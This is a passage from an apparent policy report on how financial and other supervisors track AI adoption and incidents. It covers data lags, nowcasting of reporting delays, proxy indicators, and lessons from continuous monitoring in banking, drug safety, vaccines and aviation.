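There seems to be no documented case in which a supervisor made a worse decision about AI because its data were old. The closest example is a policy document, the UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on 14 July 2026. It uses the 16% figure for all businesses, 21% for finance and real estate together, and 75% for financial firms in the Bank and FCA survey. The first two were more than 14 months old, and the third came from the survey's 2024 edition.

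The government had already finished the interviews for its second wave, but newer figures from both surveys were still months from publication. The plan gives the dates of its data and mentions the new financial survey, so a careful reader would know that the figures were old, but by then the 16% figure was about half the true level.

It is much harder to show that the old percentages made the plan worse. Its recommendations came largely from discussions with firms, regulators and trade bodies, who asked for clearer guidance and wider access to the regulators' testing programmes. Those problems would have existed whether the figure was 16% or 32%. Higher figures might have made some recommendations more urgent, such as a shared record of AI incidents and near misses, which the plan gives only medium priority. But nothing in the plan suggests that the old percentages were the reason for this.

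Another passage in the plan had gone out of date before publication, as survey data can. It describes several large AI and cloud providers as outside direct regulatory oversight. According to Wraight, UK regulators were due to start overseeing four large cloud companies on 13 July, the day before the plan was published. Officials presumably wrote the passage earlier. The plan's broader point about AI developers could still be right, since the four companies were chosen as cloud providers.

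To prove that old data harmed a decision, a researcher would need to know which figures officials relied on, what newer figures would have shown, and what officials would have done with them. Authorities rarely publish all of this. They also combine surveys with meetings and news, which can hide the effect of any one source. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred. Without one, though, the argument for faster data currently depends on measured errors and plausible consequences.

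### Findings that last longer

Old findings about how firms manage AI can remain accurate after the counts have changed. Data quality and access to skilled staff were the top two barriers to adopting AI in the Cambridge Centre's 2020 survey. In 2026, data quality was still the leading barrier and talent was still among the main ones. A supervisor still relying on the 2020 results in 2026 would have been roughly right about what was holding firms back, but would have missed generative AI altogether.

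Views about regulation have also lasted. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank of England still cited feedback in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. Financial Institutions News traces this feedback to 2022. The adoption plan suggests that it was still broadly accurate, since firms continued to support the existing approach and mainly wanted help applying it.

ASIC's main finding about AI use, based on data from December 2023, was that firms were mostly cautious. AI usually helped people make decisions instead of making them alone, and it had little direct contact with customers. ASIC warned that this could change quickly. No later Australian review shows whether it did, but the 2026 UK results suggest that the finding still partly holds. Few UK firms had broadly autonomous agents, and no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as making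 trades or approving customer outcomes. But 46% had agents that could carry out actions within set rules, so a supervisor that still assumed AI only gave advice would have been wrong about many firms.

Even an accurate finding about governance can support an outdated conclusion. ASIC thought any gap between firms' use of AI and their slower-moving controls would probably widen. Suppose a firm has enough staff to check 10 AI systems a year. If it grows from 10 systems to 40, the old description of its staffing is still correct, but the firm can now check only a quarter of its systems each year. The supervisor would need a new count of systems, though it might not need a new governance review.

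The choice of measure can matter as much as the age of the data. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The ONS gives the UK figure from this research as 71%, about twice the 35% in its own survey. It attributes the difference partly to its narrower measure of use and partly to the size of the businesses included. At the fastest pace measured among UK businesses, use would take almost a year to double, so a supervisor with the wrong measure could be as far from the truth as one with year-old data.

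The executives who used AI regularly did so for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A supervisor mainly concerned about how heavily firms depend on AI may therefore learn more from one well-designed question about the extent of use than from frequent updates of the percentage of firms that use it at all.

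### When deciding takes longer than finding out

Old data may also matter less than slow decisions. The response to Mythos fits this view. Regulators were discussing the new models with banks within weeks, but it was about seven months before Financial News reported that the Bank of England, its regulatory arm and the FCA had set out non-binding practices for dealing with faster cyber attacks. A quicker survey would not have brought these practices forward by much, because the authorities already knew about the risk.

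Oversight of important technology suppliers took longer still. UK regulators published final rules for these "critical third parties" in November 2024. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and the regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026, about 20 months after publishing the final rules.

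The authorities had recent data when they finished the rules, because the Bank and the FCA published their 2024 survey in the same month. But oversight was slow to start, and by July 2026 the suppliers' share of high-materiality AI systems had risen from the 35% in that survey to about 53%. Some of the delay was probably necessary, since the Treasury had to decide which companies were important enough to be covered and the rules place serious duties on them.

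Fresh data matters even when decisions are slow, because the age of the data adds to the time the decision takes. Suppose officials start work on a rule with evidence that is 15 months old, and the rule takes effect 20 months later. If the number of AI systems doubles every year, firms will then have about seven and a half times as many systems as the evidence showed. Either using evidence 12 months newer or finishing the rule 12 months sooner would cut this to just under four times.

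Officials can also update their evidence while they work on a rule. If they revise the rule with three-month-old data just before it takes effect, the gap between the data and the rule is only three months, however long the earlier work took. New data are therefore most useful to an authority with slow procedures late in the process, if it is still willing to change the rule.

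## Can statistics correct for the delay?

Analysts with late data can estimate how many events have happened but do not yet appear in the records, or they can use a *proxy indicator*, a quickly available measure that replaces a slow survey. Both are forms of *nowcasting*, estimating the present value of a quantity from partial, late or indirect data. Both assume that something has stayed the same since the last good measurement, which is risky when AI changes within months.

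### Estimating the reports still to come

Insurers have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet. Epidemiologists face the same problem when doctors' reports of a disease take weeks to arrive. Both measure how long past reports took and use those delays to scale up the newest counts. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) applies this method to cyber incidents, using data from the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide. It draws on earlier work on AIDS, COVID-19, insurance claims and the 2011 E. coli outbreak in Germany.

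Suppose 40% of AI incidents normally reach a database within a month, and the database has 20 so far from the latest month. Dividing 20 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 50 incidents, so about 30 are still missing. This estimate is uncertain because the number of reports that arrive in time varies by chance. If 50 incidents happen and each has a 40% chance of arriving within the month, the number that arrive has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.5. Dividing by 0.4 again gives the standard deviation of the estimate, about 8.7 incidents. A rough 95% range is about two standard deviations either side of the estimate, from 33 to 67.

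The same calculation removes the false decline in the earlier example, in which 40 incidents happened every month but the newest months looked quieter:

| Month | In the database | Share normally recorded by then | Estimate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 40 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| October | 36 | 90% | 40 | 36 to 44 |
| November | 30 | 75% | 40 | 33 to 47 |
| December | 20 | 50% | 40 | 28 to 52 |

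If 80 incidents had happened in December and reports of 40 had arrived, the estimate would be 80, with a range of about 62 to 98. A supervisor could then see the increase without waiting for the remaining reports.

These ranges account only for chance, not for changes in how quickly reports arrive. In the first example, if quicker reporting has raised the share recorded within a month from 40% to 60%, the same 20 records imply about 33 incidents instead of 50. A supervisor who did not know about the change would overestimate the number of incidents by 50%.

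A supervisor cannot tell from the newest count which estimate is right, because 50 incidents with slow reporting and 33 with quick reporting both produce 20 records. Counts for slightly older months can help show whether reporting has sped up. If a database normally holds 40% of a month's incidents after one month and 80% after three, half of the reports received within three months arrive in the first. If that proportion rises to three-quarters, reporting has probably become quicker. But this check takes two more months, and until then, if an extra editor has sped up reporting, a supervisor could mistake the higher count for a rise in harm.

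Small counts cause another problem. If none of a month's incidents has arrived yet, the count is zero, and dividing it by any share still gives zero. This matters for self-driving cars because the AI Incident Database has no vehicle incidents in more than half of months.

### What an incident database has to store

To make this correction, an analyst needs to know when each incident happened, when somebody first reported it publicly and when it entered the database. The analyst also needs saved copies of the whole database. The analyst can then test the correction by running it on a copy from a year ago and comparing the estimates with what the database contains now.

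Many records don't say when the harm began. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 incidents from three public databases and could find that date for only 1,036. For the other 865, they had to use the date listed in the database. This makes delays look shorter than they were, so the correction will be too small.

### The attempt by Abraham and colleagues

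Only Abraham and colleagues appear to have published a statistical correction for delays in reporting AI incidents. They calculated the time from each incident to the press reports about it, leaving out negative delays and delays of more than five years, which typically removed 8–13% of records. They then scaled up the counts for the newest months, raising the deepfake count for the latest month by up to five times.

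A fivefold correction would mean that only a fifth of the incidents had become public. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021, which suggests that the press had reported at least half of a month's incidents by the end of the month. Five was the maximum allowed, so the actual correction may have been smaller.

The vehicle figures are also inconsistent. The curve fitted to the delays implies that about 59% of reports appear within 30 days and 82% within six months, but the correction stops after six months because 95% of the recorded delays were shorter than that.

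Their method may also miss some of the delay. It measures the time until the press reports an incident, so it doesn't account for articles still waiting for an editor. Recent incidents also make reporting look quicker than it is, because those that take longer to come to light are not yet in the data. The researchers downloaded their data on 13 October 2025, so an incident from early August was included only if it came to light within about ten weeks.

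Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to appear, so reporting seems to have become faster. Abraham and colleagues assumed that delays were stable within the period they used, and recommend that future models let delays change over time.

Correcting for delay did not make the vehicle data match California's compulsory collision reports. The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of incidents. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that experts who know the industry have to interpret the counts.

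Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous or just more common. To separate the two, Abraham and colleagues compared deepfake incidents with the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Incidents reached their highest rate, 13.2 a month, between February and September 2025, but relative to the tools' popularity they were close to the historical average. Popularity on GitHub reflects programmers' interest, so it may be a poor guide to how many deepfakes people make.

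### A survey every two weeks

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is one of the most frequently updated sources on AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains that the survey has a sample of 1.2 million firms. The Bureau contacts them in groups of 200,000, so it reaches each firm every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms answered each round, a tenth of those asked.

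The U.S. Census Bureau releases new results every other Thursday (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) came out in May 2026 and included answers collected up to 3 May, so the publication lag was less than four weeks. With new results every two weeks, the newest data are on average less than five weeks old, compared with 15 months for the biennial survey described earlier.

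Results vary a lot from one survey to the next, so analysts usually average several, which makes the data older. Allen averages four surveys and Willison six. With six surveys, the answers are on average five weeks older than those in the newest survey alone.

The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, which interrupted the series. It had asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function. Allen's figures imply that about 10% of firms used AI in September 2025 under the old wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for early November under the new wording and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

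No single factor converts the old figures into new ones. When the question changed, the reported share rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. A statistical office can link two versions of a question by asking both for a few months, and a supervisor could do the same when it revises a questionnaire.

The Financial Stability Board valued the survey's frequency and low cost, but found its coverage of the largest financial institutions uneven. This is a problem because, by Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees employ 56% of US workers but supply only 2.2% of the survey's responses, from about 440 firms across all industries. These firms also use AI much more than small firms do, with 40.7% using it in Willison's average from October 2026.

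Allen also compared the Census figure for late 2025, 18% of firms, with a survey of executives whose answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. He attributes most of the gap to the mix of firms in each survey and to weighting large firms more heavily. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a longer set of Census questions from about the same time, found only 32% after weighting firms by employment, so the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents must also matter a great deal.

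The Census survey can partly make up for its lag by asking firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared these expectations with actual use six months later. In late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Expectations had been less accurate in 2023, so a supervisor should regularly check them against actual use before relying on them.

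### Payments, job postings and patents

Payment records show AI purchases without anyone filling in a questionnaire. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported in October that more than half of businesses had paid for an AI product or service as of September. The data come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software.

It is unlikely that twice as many businesses pay for AI as use it, so this figure and the Census Bureau's probably differ because they cover different businesses and define AI differently. Payment records also miss free tools and AI built into other software.

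The Financial Stability Board suggests job postings as another proxy and names several data providers, including Indeed Hiring Lab and Lightcast. Employers usually advertise before they hire, so postings can give early notice of plans to build AI systems. Postings are much less useful for detecting AI that firms buy, since a bank may not need to recruit AI specialists to use a supplier's system.

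Patent data have the same weakness and are much slower, because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. The Board found that AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks grew for most of the past decade but levelled off in the last three years. Banks were adopting generative AI during those three years, so the patent figures would have misled a supervisor.

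### Company filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe risks that matter to investors in annual reports and update those descriptions quarterly. The largest have 60 days to file an annual report and 40 days to file a quarterly one. Analysts can search the reports for mentions of AI, but the Financial Stability Board warned that firms whose business depends on AI may be reluctant to reveal how they use it.

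Filings are a poor guide to AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved disclosed before and after. For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. The share was 33% for system failures, but 98% for harms such as disinformation that affect society broadly. Companies themselves reported only 1.7% of the incidents.

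Many developers do not have to file with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, 6,771 involved no registered company. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Trends in filings can also mislead. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Companies changed what they disclosed, but AI risks did not necessarily grow sixfold.

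### Usage data from AI developers

AI developers can see how people use their models almost immediately. Anthropic publishes some of this information in the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts samples of people's use of its Claude models by task. The January edition, Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), used data from November 2025, which were at least six weeks old when it was published. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) appeared on 24 March, 40 days after the end of the week it covered.

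Anthropic's June report (2026) used continuous daily sampling instead of these one-week samples. For example, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The public learned this about two months later. A supervisor with direct access to such data could notice a sudden change in use much sooner than one that waits for the report.

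The index describes what people do with AI in more detail than the Census survey does, but it covers only one developer's models. It also leaves out businesses that use Claude through another company's cloud service, which could include many large firms. Anthropic warned that chat transcripts no longer capture everything people do with AI, because Claude now carries out long tasks on its own. The company decides what to measure and publish, and each improvement in its methods makes new editions harder to compare with earlier ones.

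Anthropic also surveyed its users, but the 9,700 people in its sample were not typical of the workforce. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

| Proxy | New data | Publication lag | Coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Every two weeks | Under four weeks | US firms of all sizes | How critical each use is, and many of the largest financial firms |
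| Payment records | Monthly | Under a month | One payment company's customers | Free tools and AI inside other software |
| Job postings | Daily or weekly | Days to weeks | Employers that advertise jobs | AI bought from suppliers |
| Patents | Continuous | About 18 months | Firms that patent inventions | AI bought from suppliers, and unpatented systems |
| Company filings | Quarterly and yearly | 40 to 60 days for the largest companies | Companies registered with the SEC | Private developers, and most harms to society |
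| Anthropic Economic Index | Every two to three months | About six weeks | Users of Claude | Other developers' models |

The Financial Stability Board recommends using several proxies together. This helps most when the proxies miss different things. Job postings and patents both miss AI that firms buy, so agreement between them is weak evidence about purchased AI. Payment records could help fill that gap.

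### Using a slow survey to anchor a fast indicator

Supervisors can also combine a fast proxy with a slow survey that measures what they want to know. Suppose a detailed survey finds that 20% of banks use AI in lending decisions, at a time when 40% of banks are advertising AI jobs. If 60% are advertising AI jobs a year later, supervisors can apply the same ratio and estimate that 30% now use AI in lending.

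The supervisor can check its estimate against the next survey. If the true share is 36%, the ratio has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, and the supervisor can revise its estimates for the months between the surveys. Halfway through the year, when 50% of banks were advertising, it would have estimated 25%. Using a ratio of 0.55, midway between the two, raises that to 27.5%. Statistical offices use similar methods, known as *benchmarking*, to bring monthly or quarterly figures into line with more complete annual ones.

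The supervisor must run the detailed survey at least twice to tell how far the ratio drifts. The proxy therefore makes a slow survey more useful between editions but cannot replace it. If the supervisor stopped the survey to save money, its estimates would still look current, but nobody would know when they had become wrong.

The Census Bureau already has both parts of such a system. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), it added detailed questions about AI to its regular survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. It published the results on 7 May, almost three months after collection ended. Those questions produced the estimates of 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment.

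If the ratio between those two figures stayed the same, the 24.6% of firms using AI by early October 2026 would correspond to about 44% after weighting. That estimate would be too high if small firms had been catching up with large ones. The Bureau publishes its two-weekly results by firm size, so an analyst could check this without waiting for another set of detailed questions.

### What nobody records

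Neither kind of correction can reveal a use or harm that nobody records. Scaling up the newest counts works only for incidents that will eventually reach the database. A type of incident that never gets there has no past delays to measure, so its estimate stays at zero. A proxy can likewise miss a new kind of use. For example, combining a fast indicator with a detailed survey will not reveal AI tools that staff use without permission if neither source covers them.

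Incident counts also depend on who chooses to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection of failures by AI agents, cautions that its counts do not estimate how often agents fail. One independent research site supplies more of the collection's records than any other source. If that site closed, the count could fall even if agents were failing more often.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many events went unrecorded by comparing several sources, a method called *capture-recapture*. Suppose one database contains 100 incidents, another contains 60, and 30 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there must be 200 in total. The two databases together contain 130, so about 70 are in neither. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean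 Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate the number of fatal incidents that none of them recorded.

The simple version of this method assumes that the sources find incidents independently. If both databases rely on the same newspapers, they will share more incidents. With 50 in common instead of 30, the estimated total falls to 120 and the hidden number to 10, even if many more incidents never made the news. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to synthetic data on AI agents' actions and identifies six conditions for using it with incomplete logs.

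The main AI incident databases do not meet the assumption of independence, because they all rely heavily on the press. Matching their records is also difficult. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that two of them store different information in different structures, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that the OECD's monitor sometimes combines several events in one record. Customer complaints or insurance claims would make a better second source, because people can file them whether or not the press covers the incident.

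Some harms would still appear in neither source. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never learn that AI was involved, and so have no reason to complain. To find such cases, a supervisor would have to examine decisions itself, for example by taking a random sample of rejected applications and asking experienced lending staff to reassess them.

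## How do supervisors in finance, medicine and transport already watch continuously?

Some supervisors already work from the underlying records instead of waiting for firms to describe them. Rwanda's central bank collects data from banks' computer systems every day, US health agencies check new vaccines against medical records every week, and US airlines share flight recordings with the aviation authority. Most of these systems have little to do with AI, but their histories show what continuous supervision requires and how it can fail.

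### Data straight from banks' systems

The National Bank of Rwanda oversees banks, insurers, pension funds and hundreds of savings cooperatives, and collects their data in a central Electronic Data Warehouse. A regulation it issued in July 2018 gives firms two ways to supply data (National Bank of Rwanda, 2018). The firm's system can automatically send data directly to the warehouse, with no manual changes, or the firm's staff can prepare and send the data.

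The National Bank of Rwanda's *Directive No 2500/2018* (2018) requires firms to supply records of cash purchases and sales of foreign currency by 6 pm the same day, and other daily data on the next working day. Monthly and quarterly data are due within five working days of the end of the period. Monthly data that arrive a week after the month ends are about three weeks old on average while in use. The directive also lists the fields that each type of firm must fill in and the fines for failing to comply.

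At its launch, the warehouse covered eight banks, three microfinance institutions, two money transfer operators and one mobile network, according to the World Bank's *Leveraging 'suptech' for financial inclusion in Rwanda* ("suptech" is short for supervisory technology). The savings cooperatives kept sending Excel files because many had no computer system to draw data from. Broeders and Prenio (2018) reported in *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)* that the central bank collected data on mobile money and money transfers as often as every 15 minutes.

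The clearest gain in speed is in measuring access to financial services. Rwanda used to measure this with a national survey every four years, so the results would have been two years old on average even if they had been published immediately. The central bank now updates a dashboard weekly from firms' records, according to CGAP's *Granular data for more equitable financial systems*. The survey is still useful because firms' records don't cover people without accounts.

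Supervisors who collect data daily can still get incomplete records. *Remittance Data Reporting* (Kamali, 2023) describes how firms report every international money transfer, including its amount, its purpose and the country at the other end. But some of these fields are optional or not standardised on platforms such as Western Union, so local firms that use those platforms struggle to supply them. A bank that buys its AI from an outside supplier could similarly struggle to tell its supervisor which version of a model made a decision.

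Parts of the Rwandan system were still slow six years after the regulation. *Rwanda Monetary and Financial Statistics Mission* (Allkurti, 2025), an IMF report on a mid-2024 visit, found that only 7 of 11 private pension funds reported through the warehouse. The country's 458 small deposit-taking lenders still reported quarterly, so the monthly statistics repeated their last figures until new ones arrived. These lenders make up 97% of deposit-taking institutions but hold only about 9% of the assets, so the delay matters much more for protecting rural savers than for monitoring the whole financial system.

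Some of the data were also wrong. The Development Bank of Rwanda's figures included negative deposits and negative loans, which officials blamed on poor reporting. The warehouse has automatic checks, including one that rejects missing values, but they evidently did not stop these negative values.

### Austria's shared reporting platform

Austrian banks chose a design that keeps the central bank further from the raw records. In 2014 seven of them founded a company, Austrian Reporting Services (AuRep), to run the software that produces their reports. *Managing the processing chain from banks' source data* (Kienecker, Sedlacek and Turner, 2018) reports that AuRep covers more than 90% of the banking sector.

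Each bank copies the details of its loans, deposits and securities into a standard database called the basic cube. The banks and the central bank together wrote the rules that turn these details into reports. One rule marks a loan as overdue if the reporting date is more than 90 days after a payment was due. Because all the banks apply the same rule, a rise in overdue loans cannot come from a bank changing its definition.

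The finished reports go to the central bank, whose staff cannot open the basic cube. AuRep's staff cannot see the real data either, although banks give them anonymised records for testing. The law does not require banks to use the shared database. They committed to it in an agreement with the central bank, as Sedlacek explains in *New Ways in Reporting for Austrian Banks*.

Austrian banks submit data on individual loans monthly and quarterly rather than continuously, according to *Granular credit data*, a page from Austria's central bank (OeNB). The main gain is that the authorities can request new information faster. When the European Central Bank began requiring loan-by-loan data, Austria's shared database, the "basic cube", already contained two-thirds of the required details. Without it, each bank would have had to interpret and program the whole request separately.

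The central bank's accounts describe expected benefits but don't measure delays before and after, so it is unclear how much time this saved. They describe the risks more specifically. Kienecker and colleagues warned that the number of linked processes and the volume of data could cause "massive performance problems". A serious fault at AuRep could delay reports from almost the whole sector at once. The Paypers' *AuRep partners with Nasdaq for cloud based regulatory infrastructure* later reported that AuRep planned to move the platform to the cloud.

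### Do banks behave differently?

The best evidence that such technology changes what banks do comes from Brazil, whose central bank uses software to look for signs of risk in banks' data. Financial Forum's *SupTech risk management technological innovation moral suasion* (2025), by the economist Hans Degryse and two colleagues, compares banks that came under scrutiny because of the software with other banks, before and after the scrutiny began.

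The banks under scrutiny reported more of their loans as bad and set aside around 20% more for expected losses. They also cut credit to weaker borrowers by nearly 5%. The researchers conclude that banks became more careful because they had learned what the supervisor expected and could detect. Other banks in the same municipality also improved their reporting.

The effects were stronger when more experienced supervisors handled the case, which suggests that they did not come from the software alone. The study supports using data to decide which banks to question, but it does not compare fast data with slow data, so it cannot show how much would be lost if the data arrived a month later.

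### Reading the transaction record itself

*Embedded Supervision* (2019), by Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposes eliminating the reports that firms send to supervisors. In markets that record transactions on a shared digital ledger, such as a blockchain, the supervisor would read the ledger and check automatically whether firms were following the rules. For example, if a lender had to hold reserves worth 10% of its loans, software could add up its reserves and its loans from the ledger at any moment.

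The supervisor would first have to know that the ledger could be trusted. Auer's test is *economic finality*, which a transaction reaches when nobody could profit from reversing it. Supervision makes this harder because it gives firms a new reason to falsify records. Suppose a firm could save $10 million by hiding a loan, and could bribe enough of the people who maintain the ledger for $2 million. The record would be unsafe even if no ordinary trader had a reason to alter it. Auer argued that the design must account for how the market will react to automatic supervision, and must be backed by courts and other institutions.

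Embedded supervision is still mostly a proposal, so there are no measured gains. In principle, it could cut the publication lag and the interval between editions almost to zero, but only for facts recorded on the ledger. If an AI agent made a payment, the ledger would show the amount and the recipient but not what the customer had asked the agent to do.

### Examiners who stay at the bank

Supervisors can also station staff inside the firms they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round. They read internal reports, attend meetings and question staff without waiting for a scheduled inspection. Proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies draw on this arrangement.

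About 65 OCC examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, when traders in its London office built a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The position tripled in three months and eventually lost the bank at least $6.2 billion. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left data on this portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and answered questions with general assurances.

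The subcommittee also blamed the OCC, whose examiners did not investigate repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits and did not notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving. A simple check would have caught the missing reports and cost far less than another examiner.

Long contact can also make examiners less willing to challenge a bank. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, found that its staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating examiners reduces this risk, but each new examiner has to learn how a complicated company works.

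Even examiners who find a problem in time may not get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (Barr, 2023) concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. Before the failure, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. More frequent data might have shown the withdrawals sooner, but the underlying weaknesses needed to be fixed in the preceding months.

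### Sending questions to medical records

A drug can cause harm too rare to appear in the trials run before its approval. The FDA used to rely mainly on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report such harm. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build a system that would actively search for problems, and the result was Sentinel.

In Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep patients' records behind their own security instead of sending them to a central store. They convert the records into a common format, so that a diagnosis or prescription appears the same way everywhere. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to these partners. Each partner runs the program on its own data, checks the output and sends back summary results. The centre combines them, and FDA staff decide whether to change a drug's label, order a further study or do nothing.

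The blood thinner dabigatran shows why this can be better than counting reports. After approving it in October 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The count alone could not show whether dabigatran was more dangerous than warfarin, the older alternative, because doctors tend to report problems with a new drug more often than familiar problems with an old one. The FDA needed to know how many people took each drug and how many of them bled.

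In December 2011 the agency announced that it was investigating, and in November 2012 it reported results from Sentinel's pilot version. New users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin.

The quick answer was incomplete. In 2014 the FDA published results from a study of more than 134,000 older patients that adjusted more carefully for differences between the two groups. Patients on dabigatran had fewer strokes and deaths, but about 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines. If the FDA had waited for this study before reporting anything, doctors would have avoided a partly misleading reassurance but gone without guidance for another year and a half.

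A Sentinel query that takes only a few weeks may still cover nothing from the past several months, because insurers' claims take months to settle and partners refresh their data only periodically. The system also lacks some details needed to answer particular questions, such as laboratory test results. In those cases the FDA can require the manufacturer to run a separate study, which may take years.

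### Weekly checks on vaccines

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, needs faster answers about vaccines because millions of healthy people may receive a new one within weeks. Its Vaccine Safety Datalink connects several large healthcare organisations that hold their members' vaccination and medical records. For new vaccines, each organisation updates a standard set of files every week.

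Before the checks begin, scientists choose the medical events to count, the number of days after vaccination in which to look for them, and the comparison group. Each week they compare the number of events with the number they would expect if the vaccine had no effect. If the difference crosses a limit they set in advance, they look for data errors, read individual patients' records and, if necessary, start a full study. They set the limit higher than they would for a single test, because repeated checks produce more false alarms.

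These checks have changed medical advice. They showed more fever-related seizures among toddlers given a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox than among those given the chickenpox vaccine separately. In February 2008 the CDC's advisers withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine. Klein and colleagues (2010) later estimated one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses, an increase that an individual doctor would be very unlikely to notice.

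During the COVID-19 pandemic, the same system checked 23 serious outcomes every week. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) covered 11.8 million doses given to 6.2 million people in just over six months. No outcome crossed the limit in the main analysis, which combined all ages.

But the vaccines did cause a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Looking only at people aged 12 to 39, the researchers found about ten times as many cases in the week after vaccination as in the comparison group. Older people had little extra risk and made up much of the total, which probably hid the effect. An AI supervisor that counted wrongful loan refusals across all customers could miss a sharp rise in one small group, however often it checked.

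The system also raises false alarms. In January 2023 the CDC and the FDA announced a possible link between Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster and strokes in people aged 65 and over. Other large databases did not show the link, and the agencies did not change their advice. They could check the alarm quickly because they had several independent sources, which AI supervisors mostly lack.

### Flight data from airlines

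Modern airliners record hundreds of measurements throughout a flight, including speed, height and engine power. Many US airlines regularly download these recordings and use software to find flights that went outside set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast or too steeply. Most of these flights land safely, but their records are useful because such flights are much more common than crashes and may show where a crash could happen.

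Since 2007 airlines have also shared such data through a national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The non-profit research organisation MITRE removes details that identify the airline or crew and combines the data with pilots' voluntary safety reports and government records. A joint team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers and unions then looks for hazards common to several airlines and agrees on changes to training, equipment or procedures.

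Airlines take part voluntarily, partly because the FAA has legally promised not to use this flight data to punish an airline or pilot, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The promise gets the agency more data but makes the data less useful for supervising a particular airline. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had only limited access to the system.

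The sharing programme's effect on safety is hard to measure. The joint team reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the programme existed for only the last year or so of that period. Better equipment and earlier safety work must explain most of the fall.

The most serious known failure involved data that the FAA already had. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

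In 85 of these cases, or more than two a month for over three years, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. No one with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on the data available, so fresher data would not have helped. A supervisor can guard against such inaction by deciding beforehand which count will trigger a review and who must carry it out.

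### The FCA's live testing and its approach to AI agents

The FCA's closest equivalent for AI is a programme called AI Live Testing. A firm with an AI system that is nearly ready, or already in limited use, works with FCA staff and a technical partner to decide how to test and monitor it with real customers. The first group of firms, which the FCA named in December 2025, includes NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Taking part does not amount to official approval of the system.

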